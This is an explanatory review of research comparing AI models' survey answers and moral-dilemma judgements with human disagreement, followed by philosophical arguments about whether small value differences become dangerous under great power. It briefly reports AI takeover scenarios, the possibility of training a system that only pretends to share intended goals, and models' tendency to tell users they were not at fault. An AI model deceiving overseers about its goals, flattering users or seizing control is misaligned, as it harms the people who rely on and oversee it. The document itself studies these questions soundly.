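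Other evidence suggests that the order of the models is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with WVS respondents on 101 questions, using a distance from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about 0.31 from the respondents, GPT-5.4 about 0.34 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 0.36. *Do LLMs Have Values?* puts Claude, GPT and Gemini in the same order, but its gaps are larger, with Gemini 2.5 Pro more than twice as far from the human average as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The studies used different versions of GPT and Gemini, which may partly explain why the gaps differ.

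### A missing human baseline

Wedgwood and colleagues compared one answer from the model with the whole distribution of human answers. On questions with unordered options, their distance measure is the share of people who chose something else. On ordered scales, it is the average gap between the model's answer and a person's. In both cases, it is the typical distance between the AI and a person, the numerator of the ratio.

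The study doesn't report the denominator, the typical distance between two people, so we can't tell whether a distance of 0.34 is good or bad. If most questions split a country 70 to 30, two of its citizens would differ by 0.42 on average, and all four models would be closer to people than people are to each other. The survey data would be enough to calculate the typical distance.

### How the method changes the result

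A model's place among nations can also depend on how researchers collect its answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) gave 143 WVS questions to four small open models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, in English, German and Czech. The models either answered with a number alone or explained their reasoning first. The paper also compared greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, with sampling, in which it picks words at random according to their probabilities, so its answer can differ each time.

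He rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured the mean squared difference between a model's answers and a country's averages. Taking the square root turns this into a typical gap per question:

| Comparison with national averages | Mean squared difference | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Mistral and United States, reasoning and sampling | 0.022 | 0.15 |
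| Germany and Iran | 0.069 | 0.26 |
| Mistral and United States, reasoning and greedy decoding | 0.188 | 0.43 |

The distance between Mistral's survey answers and those of the United States depended on the decoding method, even with no change in the model's training. With sampling, it was about as small as the distances between Western countries, but with greedy decoding it was much larger than the distance between Germany and Iran.

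Part of the difference comes from averaging. Sampling gives many answers, and their average is less extreme than the single answer from greedy decoding. A person also gives only one answer. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.3 on this scale, a typical citizen's mean squared difference from their own country would be 0.09, more than the difference between Germany and Iran. When the models answered in English with a number alone, greedy decoding put three of the four between 0.082 and 0.098 from the United States. Under that assumption, these three would be about as far from the US average as a typical American is, though they would look foreign when compared with national averages.

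Libovický found that estimates of the mean squared difference needed about 100 samples to stabilize. Most earlier studies used one to ten, though Atari and colleagues used 1,000. Libovický recommends sampling with written-out reasoning, which is closer to how people use chatbots. That may be the best way to learn what users will typically see, but researchers should then compare the result with human averages.

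He also examined whether a model's opinions correlate with one another the way people's do. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions for each population, then did the same for each model, treating each conversation as a respondent. Two countries' correlation patterns were 0.64 to 0.95 apart, while a model's pattern was 1.1 to 2.1 from a country's.

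Mistral with reasoning and sampling had the smallest gap from American averages, but its pattern of correlations between answers was a distance of 1.62 from the American one. Its answers were more strongly correlated than people's, so one answer predicted the others better than it would for a person. An AI can therefore match a nation's average answer to each question and still combine its answers in an unusual way. The test covered only small models from 2023 and 2024.

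The models' answers also may not be comparable with the respondents' answers. To avoid refusals, Libovický changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life", so the models were commenting on people in general while the respondents had described themselves. He also notes that using surveys means assuming a link between what people say and what they do. For example, someone who says men should do their share of housework may vote accordingly. A model may endorse a value in a questionnaire and still write texts that conflict with it.

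Instructions can also change a model's answers substantially. In one experiment in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, a prompt designed to raise a small Qwen model's score for power increased it from 0.44 to 0.85. That shift of 0.41 on one value is nearly as large as the greatest distance between two nations across all ten values.

### Languages and countries

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable various actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), in the languages used for WVS and European Values Study interviews. The model's answers varied between languages, but they matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between WEIRD and other countries than the survey responses did.

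The model condemned bribery, cheating on taxes and dodging fares more strongly than people did in most countries. This suggests one way a model can fall outside the range of national averages. Suppose 70 percent of people answer 1 to a question about bribery and the others answer 4 on average. The national average is then 1.9. If every nation looks roughly like this, a model that answers 1 is below every national average, even though it agrees with most people in each country. Someone who gave the most common answer to every question could therefore have an unusual profile.

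Wedgwood and colleagues tested language and nationality separately in 13 combinations of language and country. Changing the language altered the models' answers but hardly brought them closer to those of the language's speakers. The average change ranged from 0.012 closer for Gemini to 0.034 farther for Qwen3-235B. Telling the model where the user came from usually helped slightly more.

The largest improvement usually came from asking the model to predict how someone from the country would answer. With this prompt, GPT-5.4's distance from people fell from 0.343 to 0.270. The model evidently contained information about other countries' opinions that its own answers didn't reflect. A study that asks for predictions therefore measures how well a model predicts people's answers, and a smaller distance shouldn't count as evidence that it shares their values.

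Predictions improved most for questions about religion and least for those about trust in institutions and democracy. They also helped much more for countries such as Jordan and India than for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the models' usual answers needed only small corrections. Some results leave out many questions because the models didn't always give a usable answer. Gemini gave one in only 79 percent of cases when asked to predict, and the missing questions may be those on which it differs most from people.

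*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine older open models could answer as people of a given country, age, sex, education or income. Across 59 countries, the models imitated people from richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. Prompts in the local language generally improved accuracy, though not for every model.

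### Advice instead of questionnaires

People ask chatbots for advice about their parents or their marriage more often than they ask them to fill in surveys. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas of this kind from users in ten countries. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the study's estimate of local values.

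That gap is unreliable because the study seems to have used the wrong survey questions. It uses questions 71 and 75 of the WVS to measure attitudes to authority and gender, but Wedgwood and colleagues list both under trust in institutions. It also uses question 31 for obedience and question 45 for divorce, while they list question 31 under gender and question 45 under traditional authority. Even with the right questions, it is unclear whether a score for advice and a rescaled survey answer would be on the same scale. The two scoring models also agreed only moderately (r = 0.575).

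The comparisons between prompts don't depend on the survey. When users stated their country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in their own language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice didn't differ significantly. Averaging the three models would largely cancel out these effects, even though users of Claude and Gemini would still get different advice after switching languages.

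## Moral dilemmas on which people agree and on which they split

Surveys usually ask about a value in general, such as the importance of obedience, while a dilemma sets values against each other in a particular case. When many people judge the same case, researchers can see how their answers divide. They can then compare a model with people separately on easy cases, where nearly everyone agrees, and on close ones, where people split about evenly. An overall average hides this distinction, even though disagreeing with nearly everyone about an easy case is less ordinary than disagreeing with half of people about a close one.

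### Forty million choices about driverless cars

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest collection of such judgements. Visitors to the study's website chose whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these choices.

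Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session. One was random, and the other 12 tested six preferences, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit people, and high or low social status. Each dilemma also varied whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car stayed on course, so the experiment measured nine preferences in total.

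The researchers measured the strength of each preference by its average marginal component effect, which is the probability of sparing characters with a feature minus the probability of sparing characters with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. An effect of 0 means no preference, and 1 means people always spare the characters with the feature. For age, the effect was 0.49. Since the car spares either the young or the old, the two probabilities add up to 1, so people spared the young about 74.5 percent of the time and the old 25.5 percent.

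The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference among the 492,921 participants who answered questions about themselves. Splitting participants by any of these characteristics never reversed a preference.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, grouped them by their nine preferences, and found three clusters:

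| Cluster | Examples | How it stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Humans clearly ahead of pets, as in the Eastern cluster |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France | Stronger preference for the young, women, the fit and high status, and a weaker one for humans over pets |

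The three clusters shared a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and a moderate preference for sparing people who were crossing legally. People in countries culturally farther from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, also tended to make choices that differed more from Americans' choices (correlation 0.49).

Awad and colleagues think the volunteers who took part resembled people who are online and interested in technology more than they resembled their countries' populations as a whole. The agreement with survey data suggests that the differences between countries are real, but the size of each preference is less certain.

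### What an average preference leaves out

An effect of 0.49 can come from very different populations. Everyone might be torn, so that people split about three to one on every dilemma between young and old. Or three quarters of people might always spare the young and the rest always spare the old. Or everyone might agree on every dilemma and spare the young in three quarters of them, depending on the other circumstances. On average, two people would agree on about 62 percent of the dilemmas in the first two cases and on all of them in the third.

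The Moral Machine's data can't easily show which dilemmas people agree on and which they split on. Its dilemmas were drawn from about 26 million possibilities, and it collected only about one and a half choices per possible dilemma. We therefore know how much people disagree for each preference and each country, but not for each dilemma.

A person may follow a strict rule and have an effect of 1, even though the population's average is far lower. Awad and colleagues mention people who might always let the car go straight on. A model with an effect of 0.9 is more rigid than the average of millions of people, but it may be no more rigid than many individuals.

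### Language models make the same choices

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, put written versions of the dilemmas to four models and found them more uncompromising than people. The follow-up by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, covered 52 models released up to late 2024. The table gives some of its results. A negative number means a model preferred the opposite.

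| Preference | All people together | Some models |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | GPT-4 above 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 to 0.7 | GPT-4 above 0.9, Gemma 2 9B −0.4 |
| Young over old | 0.5 | GPT-4o 0.2 |
| Legal crossing over illegal | 0.3 to 0.4 | GPT-4o 0.8 |
| High status over low | 0.3 | Claude 3 Opus −0.3 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | Claude 3 Opus −0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | Claude 3 Opus 0.7 |
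| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | GPT-4o above 0.5, Claude 3 Opus −0.4 |

The human column is a worldwide average, so it doesn't show whether a model falls within the range of countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) points out that in all 117 countries ranked on the Moral Machine's website, people on balance favoured the larger group, the younger characters and those of higher status. The preference for sparing more lives was weakest in Japan. A model that reverses any of these three preferences is therefore outside the range of national averages, as Claude 3 Opus is on status and Gemma 2 9B is on the number of lives.

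A model can fall outside the human range for a good reason. In 2017 a German government commission ruled that driverless cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. A model that followed this rule exactly would have an effect of 0 for age and status, which would put it outside the range of all 117 countries. Favouring a homeless person over an executive may also reflect a principle of protecting the vulnerable, as bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest. A preference for killing more people rather than fewer is harder to justify.

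Some of these strange preferences may come from the test itself. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), Llama 3 70B tended to choose to run over the larger group, and humans rather than pets. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study, the same model preferred saving humans over pets about as strongly as people do, and was among the closest to people overall. A model that confuses the group it is saving with the group it is hitting would appear to have terrible values. Researchers could check for this confusion by asking the model which group survives.

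### How far from the average a person can be

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto measured a model's distance from the human average across all nine preferences as the square root of the summed squared differences between the model's effects and the worldwide human effects. The distance was 0.6 to 0.8 for GPT-4, 0.9 to 1.0 for GPT-4o and the related o1 model, and about 2.0 for two small Gemma 2 models.

The study doesn't give this distance for individual people, but we can calculate it for a hypothetical person. Suppose someone always saves humans before pets, always saves the larger group, and otherwise ignores who the characters are. Their effects would be 1 for species and number and 0 for everything else, which puts them about 0.9 from the human averages in the table, roughly the same distance as GPT-4o. Someone who always lets the car go straight on would be about 1.5 from the averages, farther than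 most of the models.

These two people may not be typical, but they show that someone who follows simple and quite ordinary moral rules can have a distance of 0.9. A proper human baseline would need the same calculation for many individuals, each judging more than thirteen dilemmas, because thirteen are too few to measure nine preferences reliably.

Larger models tend to be closer to the human average. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. Making a model ten times larger reduced its typical distance from the average by about 21 percent. On the fitted curve, the distance is about 1.4 for a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and about 0.7 for one with a trillion. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller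 ones. However, size explained only half of the variation. Takemoto also notes that the human average mainly reflects Western participants, so a larger model could move closer to this average and farther from Japan's.

### Whether models vary by country as people do

Ng and Kasneci tested this with lower-stakes choices. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, whom a robot should help first. The robot could assist either three residents with dementia or one in one dilemma, and help with rehabilitation for either a chief executive or a homeless patient in another. The researchers paired the United States, China, Japan and Mexico with their main languages, used several kinds of prompt, and collected 57,600 decisions. They checked whether the four countries ranked in the same order by the models' preferences as by people's preferences in the Moral Machine.

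The models mostly did not reproduce the differences between countries. Americans favour larger groups much more strongly than Japanese people do, but the models often chose the larger group so consistently that no such difference could appear. Their preferences also matched people's better in Western languages than in Chinese or Japanese. Prompts with contrasting examples from different cultures produced the most reliable improvement. The comparison is valid only if a country's rank is the same for a queue for help as for fatal crashes, which is plausible but untested.

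Language alone may matter less. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on driverless-car dilemmas in 107 languages. Very few models matched human preferences well overall, but the models did about as well in minor languages as in major ones.

### Everyday dilemmas with a known split

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is a better source for human disagreement on each dilemma. It draws on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters give a verdict and usually a reason.

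Models were probably trained on much of this forum. The researchers therefore used posts from the second half of 2024, had a model rewrite them in neutral language, and kept only the 7.2 percent that the model never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 each. The consensus on a dilemma is the share of commenters on the majority side, from 50 percent for an even split to 100 percent for unanimity.

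The researchers asked ten models for a verdict on each dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts. They then measured the gap between the share of human verdicts and the share of a model's verdicts that were "acceptable". If 60 percent of the human verdicts and 90 percent of the model's were "acceptable", the gap was 0.30.

The average gap was about 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. It was small where at least 90 percent of people agreed and grew as consensus fell, reaching about 0.34 for the GPT models on the most evenly split dilemmas. A panel that combined different models' answers had a slightly smaller gap, averaging 0.22 overall and about 0.30 on the most divided cases. On these cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

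Commenters judged the original posts while the models judged rewritten ones, which is a weakness of the design. If the rewriting removed a detail that made someone look selfish, the models would be more lenient for that reason alone. Commenters can also read each other's replies, which may make the consensus look stronger than it would be if people judged alone.

### Two human baselines with opposite verdicts

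The gap would grow as consensus fell even for an AI that always gave the majority verdict. If a fraction c of people give that verdict, the gap between the AI's rate and theirs is 1 − c, which is 0.05 at 95 percent consensus and 0.50 for an even split.

Now ask one person for a verdict over and over, and suppose it never changes. That person is in the majority with probability c, which gives a gap of 1 − c, and in the minority with probability 1 − c, which gives a gap of c. The average gap is

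c(1 − c) + (1 − c)c = 2c(1 − c)

A second panel of 32 people would differ from the first only by chance in who was selected. The table shows the expected gap in each case.

| Consensus | An AI that always gives the majority verdict | One consistent person | A second panel of 32 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models' gap of 0.34 is smaller than one person's, so as individuals the models are well within the human range. But the gap is more than three times as large as a second panel's, which puts them far outside the human range as stand-ins for a crowd.

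The averages support the same two conclusions. Russo and colleagues used almost equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of consensus. If the numbers were exactly equal, always giving the majority verdict would produce an average gap of 0.25, the same as the GPT models', and a single consistent person would have an average gap of 0.33.

The GPT models reached 0.25 differently. They did better than the majority strategy on the most divided dilemmas, so they must have done slightly worse on the others, which they could do only by sometimes giving the unpopular verdict more often than people did. The effect is small and rests on rounded figures, but such cases deserve a closer look because the model departs from something most people agree on.

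Because models lean towards "acceptable" on divided dilemmas, someone who asks a model about a quarrel would usually be told that they did nothing wrong, even when half of the commenters would have blamed them.

### The reasons people and models give

Russo and colleagues also compared the values mentioned in the explanations. Software picked out 3,783 different expressions, which the researchers grouped into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common. The two lists shared nine values, and autonomy came first on both, with 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

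The models mostly cite values that people also cite, but they cite a few of them much more often than people do. The difference in diversity was smaller within single dilemmas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the diversity of reasons given for the same dilemma averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for the models. Part of the breadth in people's reasons must therefore come from citing different values in different situations.

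Some of the contrast may be stylistic. Two commenters might write "your money, your choice" and "he's a grown man", where a model would write about autonomy both times. The human figures also combine many commenters' reasons, while the model figures come from ten models. A single commenter explaining all 1,618 verdicts would surely repeat some favourite values too.

The researchers widened the models' range by giving them sets of values to consider that people tend to mention on each topic. This improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3 percent and the diversity of values by 13.1 percent. As with prompts that ask a model to predict local opinion, the improvement isn't evidence that the model's own values have changed.

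### The same pattern where values are not at stake

Two studies of other tasks help explain these results, though neither measures values. In the text-sorting study *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the researchers left out one of the three people at a time, checked whether the other two agreed on a text, and compared 13 models with the person left out. In the seven tasks on which people agreed most reliably, the models matched that person on 89 percent of the texts where the other two agreed and 66 percent of those where they disagreed. In the other seven tasks, the figures were 81 and 65 percent.

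Such a drop is therefore not unique to morality. When two people disagree about a text, a third person's answer is hard to predict. Much of the disagreement also came from unclear instructions. When the researchers rewrote the rules for one task, chance-corrected agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models also improved. Some moral dilemmas may likewise divide people because the story leaves out a fact and readers fill it in differently.

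The other study, *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), is about emotions. It had 72 Americans and eight models imagine themselves in everyday situations that would make them feel, for example, guilt or pride. They rated each situation on 17 questions, such as how pleasant it was and who was responsible. For all 15 emotions, the models' ratings were more alike than those of random groups of people.

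Errors in the human ratings would make the groups' ratings differ more, even if people broadly agreed. Each situation had only 3.7 usable human ratings on average, so if the participants were divided into eight groups, each group would average less than one rating per situation. Every model, by contrast, rated every situation.

To see how much such errors matter, the researchers added random noise to the models' ratings, matched to the uncertainty in the human averages. They did this for several comparisons, with quite different results:

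| Comparison | People | Average of the eight models | After matching the error | Share of the difference that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of ratings within one emotion | 3.60 | 2.42 | 3.16 | 63% |
| Distance between different emotions | 4.65 | 5.38 | 5.25 | 18% |
| How well software can guess the emotion from the ratings (0 to 1) | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 27% |

Most of the models' apparent lack of variety within an emotion was therefore due to errors in the human ratings, but the sharper boundaries between emotions mostly remained. Some of the differences between people were also not error, because how a person's ratings differed from other people's on half of the situations predicted how they would differ on the other half (correlation 0.66).

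The Reddit comparison has no such correction, so some of its human spread may be noise that a model shouldn't be expected to reproduce.

### Closeness and spread need separate figures

Models' survey answers also varied less than people's, and the dilemmas show why this should be reported separately from closeness. Suppose every dilemma in a set splits people 70 to 30. Three AIs could then have these results:

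| How the AI answers | Agreement with a random person | Gap from the human split |
|---|---|---|
| Always with the majority | 70% | 0.30 |
| With the majority 70% of the time, at random | 58% | 0 |
| Always with the minority | 30% | 0.70 |

The first AI agrees with people as often as any AI could, but its answers show none of the variation in human answers. The second reproduces that variation in full, but agrees with a person only as often as another person would. The first ranks higher if the score rewards agreement, and the second ranks higher if it rewards matching the distribution of human answers.

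Neither result shows whether an AI's values are like a person's. The second AI has no steady view of any case. The third AI has the worst score on both measures, although it agrees with 30 percent of people on each dilemma. Its views are those of a minority if these are the same people each time, but if they are different people, nobody shares its combination of views. Only records of how individuals answered the whole set would show which is true.

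A useful report would give the share of dilemmas on which a model's answer matches the majority's, separately for each level of consensus, alongside the same figures for one person. It would also compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread among a new panel of people. For dilemmas that divide people evenly, it should state which answer the model tends to give, because the other measures don't show this.

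## Whether small differences between people stay small when someone gains great power

People who answer a survey or judge a dilemma usually have little power to bring about what they prefer. A difference in values that hardly matters between two neighbours could have enormous consequences if one of them controlled everyone's resources. Several writers have argued that a very powerful AI with slightly wrong values would be catastrophic, and their critics have asked whether the same argument applies to a very powerful human. If it does, an AI that differs from us no more than other people do might still be dangerous.

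### A shared design and a fragile future

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argues from genetics that all people have nearly the same mental design. Complex biological machinery needs many genes that work together, and a gene that helps only in combination with another can't spread much until the other is common. If an ability needed six genes and a tenth of the population carried each, only one person in a million would have all six. Complex machinery therefore ends up in practically everyone, apart from some sex differences. People still vary in details, just as two birds both have wings but one may have smoother feathers. Yudkowsky counts emotions as complex machinery, since joy, fear and disgust appear in every known culture.

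Readers objected that people still vary a great deal by human standards, and that the principle might not apply to ideas. In a reply, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky accepted the second point, because people can change their ideas in large jumps. The genetic argument is good evidence that almost everyone can feel sympathy, but it doesn't show how much they feel or for whom. Similarly, the values surveys found the same types of people in every European country, but in different proportions.

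In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts, and that losing any one of several of these would leave a future with almost nothing of worth. A mind with every human value except boredom might repeat a single excellent experience forever. A mind that valued our feelings but not what they are about might feel that it had found love or helped a friend when it had done neither. A mind that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

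He would welcome a civilisation whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but he thinks it would come about only if somebody with roughly human values worked towards it. Otherwise he expects something like a universe full of paperclips, a standard example of an outcome a machine might pursue and people would find worthless.

The kind of difference matters as much as its size. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He writes that losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value, yet we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these three. A survey distance that weights every question equally would place such aliens very far from us and an AI that lacked only sympathy very close.

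### Descendants who don't share our values

The economist Robin Hanson replies that our values were never going to control the future anyway. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) rests on three premises:

1. Human cultures can change almost without limit.
2. Over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
3. That pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

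If so, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, and some of them may become more powerful than us within our lifetimes. Hanson compares this with the most feared AI scenario, in which a single system suddenly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. The main differences he finds are that the descendants in the AI scenario are machines, that the change is much faster (implausibly so, in his view), and that a single conqueror is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of people it no longer needs.

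Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that human-level AIs will be our descendants, not a competing alien species. He thinks people who want to fight them for being strange are misapplying an evolved fear of outsiders.

Most people who responded to Hanson worried much less about future humans than about AI, because they assumed future humans would still share far more of our values. He says they couldn't explain why. Yudkowsky's genetic argument is one possible explanation, but it covers inherited machinery, while Hanson's argument is about culture. Hanson's third premise is also a forecast, and if change is slower than he predicts, people alive today have less to fear from descendants with different values.

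### Whether other people are close enough

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the fragility argument to people alive now. As he reconstructs it, two sets of values can agree closely over a familiar range of outcomes, but someone with enough power can search far beyond that range, where the agreement may break down. The best outcome by one set of values may then be no better than a random one by the other.

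This argument also applies to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with happy lives inside a simulation. Yudkowsky considers both futures worthless, so if the friends still held these views after careful reflection, they would be much like a paperclip-making AI to him. Selfishness causes the same problem more simply, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. The argument can even apply to the same person at different times, because reading a book or falling in love may slightly change someone's values.

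Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than fill it with paperclips, and he is wary of judging anyone by what they would do as an all-powerful dictator. But he argues that anyone who distrusts AIs and trusts people has to explain why differences between people are safe.

Comparing an AI's values with the disagreement among humans can make AI seem less alien or other people more so. Suppose Ben would value a future chosen by his neighbour Ada at 90 percent of his ideal, and one chosen by an AI at 88 percent. He loses 10 percent with Ada and 12 percent with the AI, a ratio of 1.2. If he would instead value Ada's future at 20 percent and the AI's at 4 percent, the losses are 80 and 96 percent, and the ratio is again 1.2. The AI is equally close to the human range in both cases, but in the second case Ben should fear both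 Ada and the AI.

### Agreement that ends outside familiar cases

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued in 2018 that moral systems agree about everyday cases because people shaped them all to fit those cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares these systems to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map.

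AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) presents divergence between human values as a danger in its own right. A utilitarian and a Christian may both work to reduce poverty today. If AI gave either of them vast power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient producers of pleasure, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each could regard the other's future as a catastrophe.

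People who worry about AI may be similarly split. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, describes some who want the future to remain recognisably human and others who want successors radically different from us. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they might disagree profoundly about what should come next.

### Ada and Ben

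A small example shows how high agreement can hide such a split. Suppose Ada cares only about *a*, such as how happy people feel, and Ben cares only about *b*, such as how far people get what they want. Most everyday improvements, such as a cure for a disease, raise both. Suppose also that across everyday options, the scores for *a* and *b* follow bell curves and correlate at 0.9.

Give Ada and Ben two random options. They agree if the option with more a also has more b. For normally distributed scores with correlation r, this happens with probability

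1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.9, Ada and Ben agree about 86 percent of the time (0.5 + 1.12/3.14). Annotators who compare chatbot answers often agree less than this, so a researcher who watched Ada and Ben make everyday choices would conclude that they had very similar values.

Ada now gains the modest power to choose the best of 1,000 everyday options for both herself and Ben. On average, her choice will be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on a and 0.9 times as much, or 2.92, on b. Ben would have got 3.24 on b by choosing for himself, so he keeps 90 percent of the possible gain. He would still keep 90 percent with a million options, so searching harder does him little harm as long as the options are of the same kind.

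Then Ada gains control of a fixed stock of resources, which she can divide between a and b. Her best choice is to put everything into a, which leaves Ben with nothing. More a now always means less b, so they disagree about every pair of divisions. Their agreement rate has fallen from 86 percent to zero, although neither has changed their values.

The everyday choices didn't predict how much people would differ once they had great power, because those choices rarely forced a trade-off between making others happy and giving them what they want. Someone with either goal would support a cure for a disease, for example. A question about how to divide a fixed budget between the two goals would have exposed the difference, but ordinary preference datasets contain few such questions.

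### Small differences and missing values

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace explicitly uses differences between people as a standard for AI. She argues that people would probably still have somewhat different values after any amount of reflection, so "human values" are a region rather than a point. If an AI's values fall within that region, its control of the future should be no worse for you, on average, than control by some other human. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went, so a slightly misaligned AI's values could match those of a possible future version of you.

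Grace admits that a future shaped by another person's values might be vastly worse for you than one shaped by your own, but she says that in that case you should worry about more general problems than AI.

She also doubts that value is fragile in the relevant way. Yudkowsky's examples remove a value entirely, whereas she expects AI training to get each value slightly wrong. She compares this to drawing faces. A face without a nose looks terrible, but programs trained on many photographs almost never leave it out. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person trying to write down everything people care about might leave out a value.

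Variations on the Ada and Ben example show how much this distinction matters. In each row, Ada divides the resources as she thinks best.

| What they value | Ada's division | Ben's result as a share of his ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Ada values only a, and Ben only b | Everything to a | 0% |
| Ada values b 90% as much as a, and Ben the reverse | Everything to a | 90% |
| Ben needs both together, and Ada has left out b | Everything to a | 0% |
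| Both need both together, with slightly different weights | 55% to a, 45% to b | 98% |

In the last two rows, Ben's satisfaction comes from multiplying the two amounts instead of adding them, so a future without b is worthless to him however much a it contains. (In the last row, Ada's satisfaction is a^0.55 × b^0.45, and Ben's has the exponents reversed.) This is close to Yudkowsky's view that one missing value ruins everything. But even here, a small error in the weights lowers Ben's satisfaction by only 2 percent. For a real AI, it therefore matters whether training leaves out a value or gets the weights slightly wrong.

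Grace's comparison with faces answers only part of that question. The programs she describes produce typical faces, but a powerful AI might search for the outcome that scores highest on its learned values, and that outcome could be unlike anything in its training data. She also mentions that training might accidentally create a system that only pretends to have the intended goals and whose real values could be almost anything.

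It can also be hard to tell a slightly different value from a missing one. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill imagine two people who both conclude that only pleasure matters. They would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently. They belong in the first row of the table if each wants the universe filled with one precisely specified experience and considers the other's choice nearly worthless, even though their philosophies sound identical. They belong in the second row if each considers the other's choice 90 percent as good.

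### Whether people would converge on reflection

The split might disappear if people had time to think. Yudkowsky's friends and opponents could turn out to share the same underlying values and disagree only because of mistakes, in which case an AI that helped them reflect would lead them to agree. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to doubt that small differences between people stay small when someone gains great power. People now agree on goods such as health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Such pressure could weaken if people no longer needed each other's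 cooperation.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot in directions five degrees apart. The walkers are less than a metre apart after ten metres, but almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. Present-day surveys measure how much people disagree after only a little reflection, so they may not show how much people would disagree after much more.

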